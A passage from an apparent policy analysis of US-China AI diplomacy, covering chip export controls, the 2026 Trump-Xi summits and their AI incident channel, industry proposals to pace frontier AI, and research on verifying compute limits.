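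American policy has been inconsistent, too. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the more capable H200. Chinese negotiators might reasonably wonder whether they could get the next restriction lifted in exchange for money, without accepting a limit on AI.

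The most serious difficulty is that controls meant to pressure China can make a freeze less attractive to it. If they raise the American advantage in compute from six to twelve times, a freeze would leave China with about 8 percent of the American total instead of 17 percent. The offer would have to let China catch up, such as through equal caps on training runs or the gradual removal of the controls. But some supporters of a slowdown think the United States can accept one only if controls slow China down as well. Washington cannot keep the controls to protect its lead and also offer to lift them in exchange for a deal.

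### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. They announced no major breakthroughs on their fundamental differences.

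The White House calls its AI talks with China the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the emergency line or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a line could help a government explain a suspicious event before its rival reacts, but it does not oblige anyone to report a training run.

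Chinese state media set out two conditions before the September talks. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States show its rules were equally effective against its own companies, which would mean investigating and externally auditing companies such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of the second condition. The first could be a useful starting point, but a compute cap restricts both dangerous and competitive uses.

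Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent said at one point that humans would be involved in any such decision, and at another that no *major* military operation should begin without a human. The second version leaves much more room for autonomous weapons. The agreement extends a narrower one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

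None of these intergovernmental steps caps training runs or chip stocks, or gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centers.

Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, and his administration opposes global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. That position would rule out a powerful new world organization, but not necessarily a bilateral agreement. At home, the administration has been willing to restrict some models: in 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks.

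Existing American limits on compute are unilateral and aimed at China. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group reports that the rule also added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling and tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. A week later, the department restricted trade with seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

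These export controls could give governments practice in tracking chips. But China gets no matching right to check American data centers, and it has previously feared back doors in Nvidia chips, so it is unlikely to see export enforcement as a neutral trial of verification.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly hour-long meeting between Trump and Xi that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The current trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027, and the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

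### Proposals from companies and researchers

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. It does not specify how governments should control the pace, so signing it does not necessarily mean supporting a compute cap.

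Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He opposes a general pause but wants American law to require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block dangerous training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

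Sacks has a point about incentives, since costly rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. But that doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and the plan would also restrict Anthropic. The larger problem for an international agreement is that China would have to trust American regulators to enforce it. Global Times had already described Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown as an effort to protect the American lead.

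On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere on how the two governments might check each other's commitments. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims and discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the available methods vary in maturity. Practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as discussions with governments and industry.

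Unofficial work of this kind does not represent the position of any government, but it could prepare for negotiations. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI is changing too quickly for a process that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing. These could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, in which engineers measure what each method detects, how soon it gives warning and which secrets it leaks.
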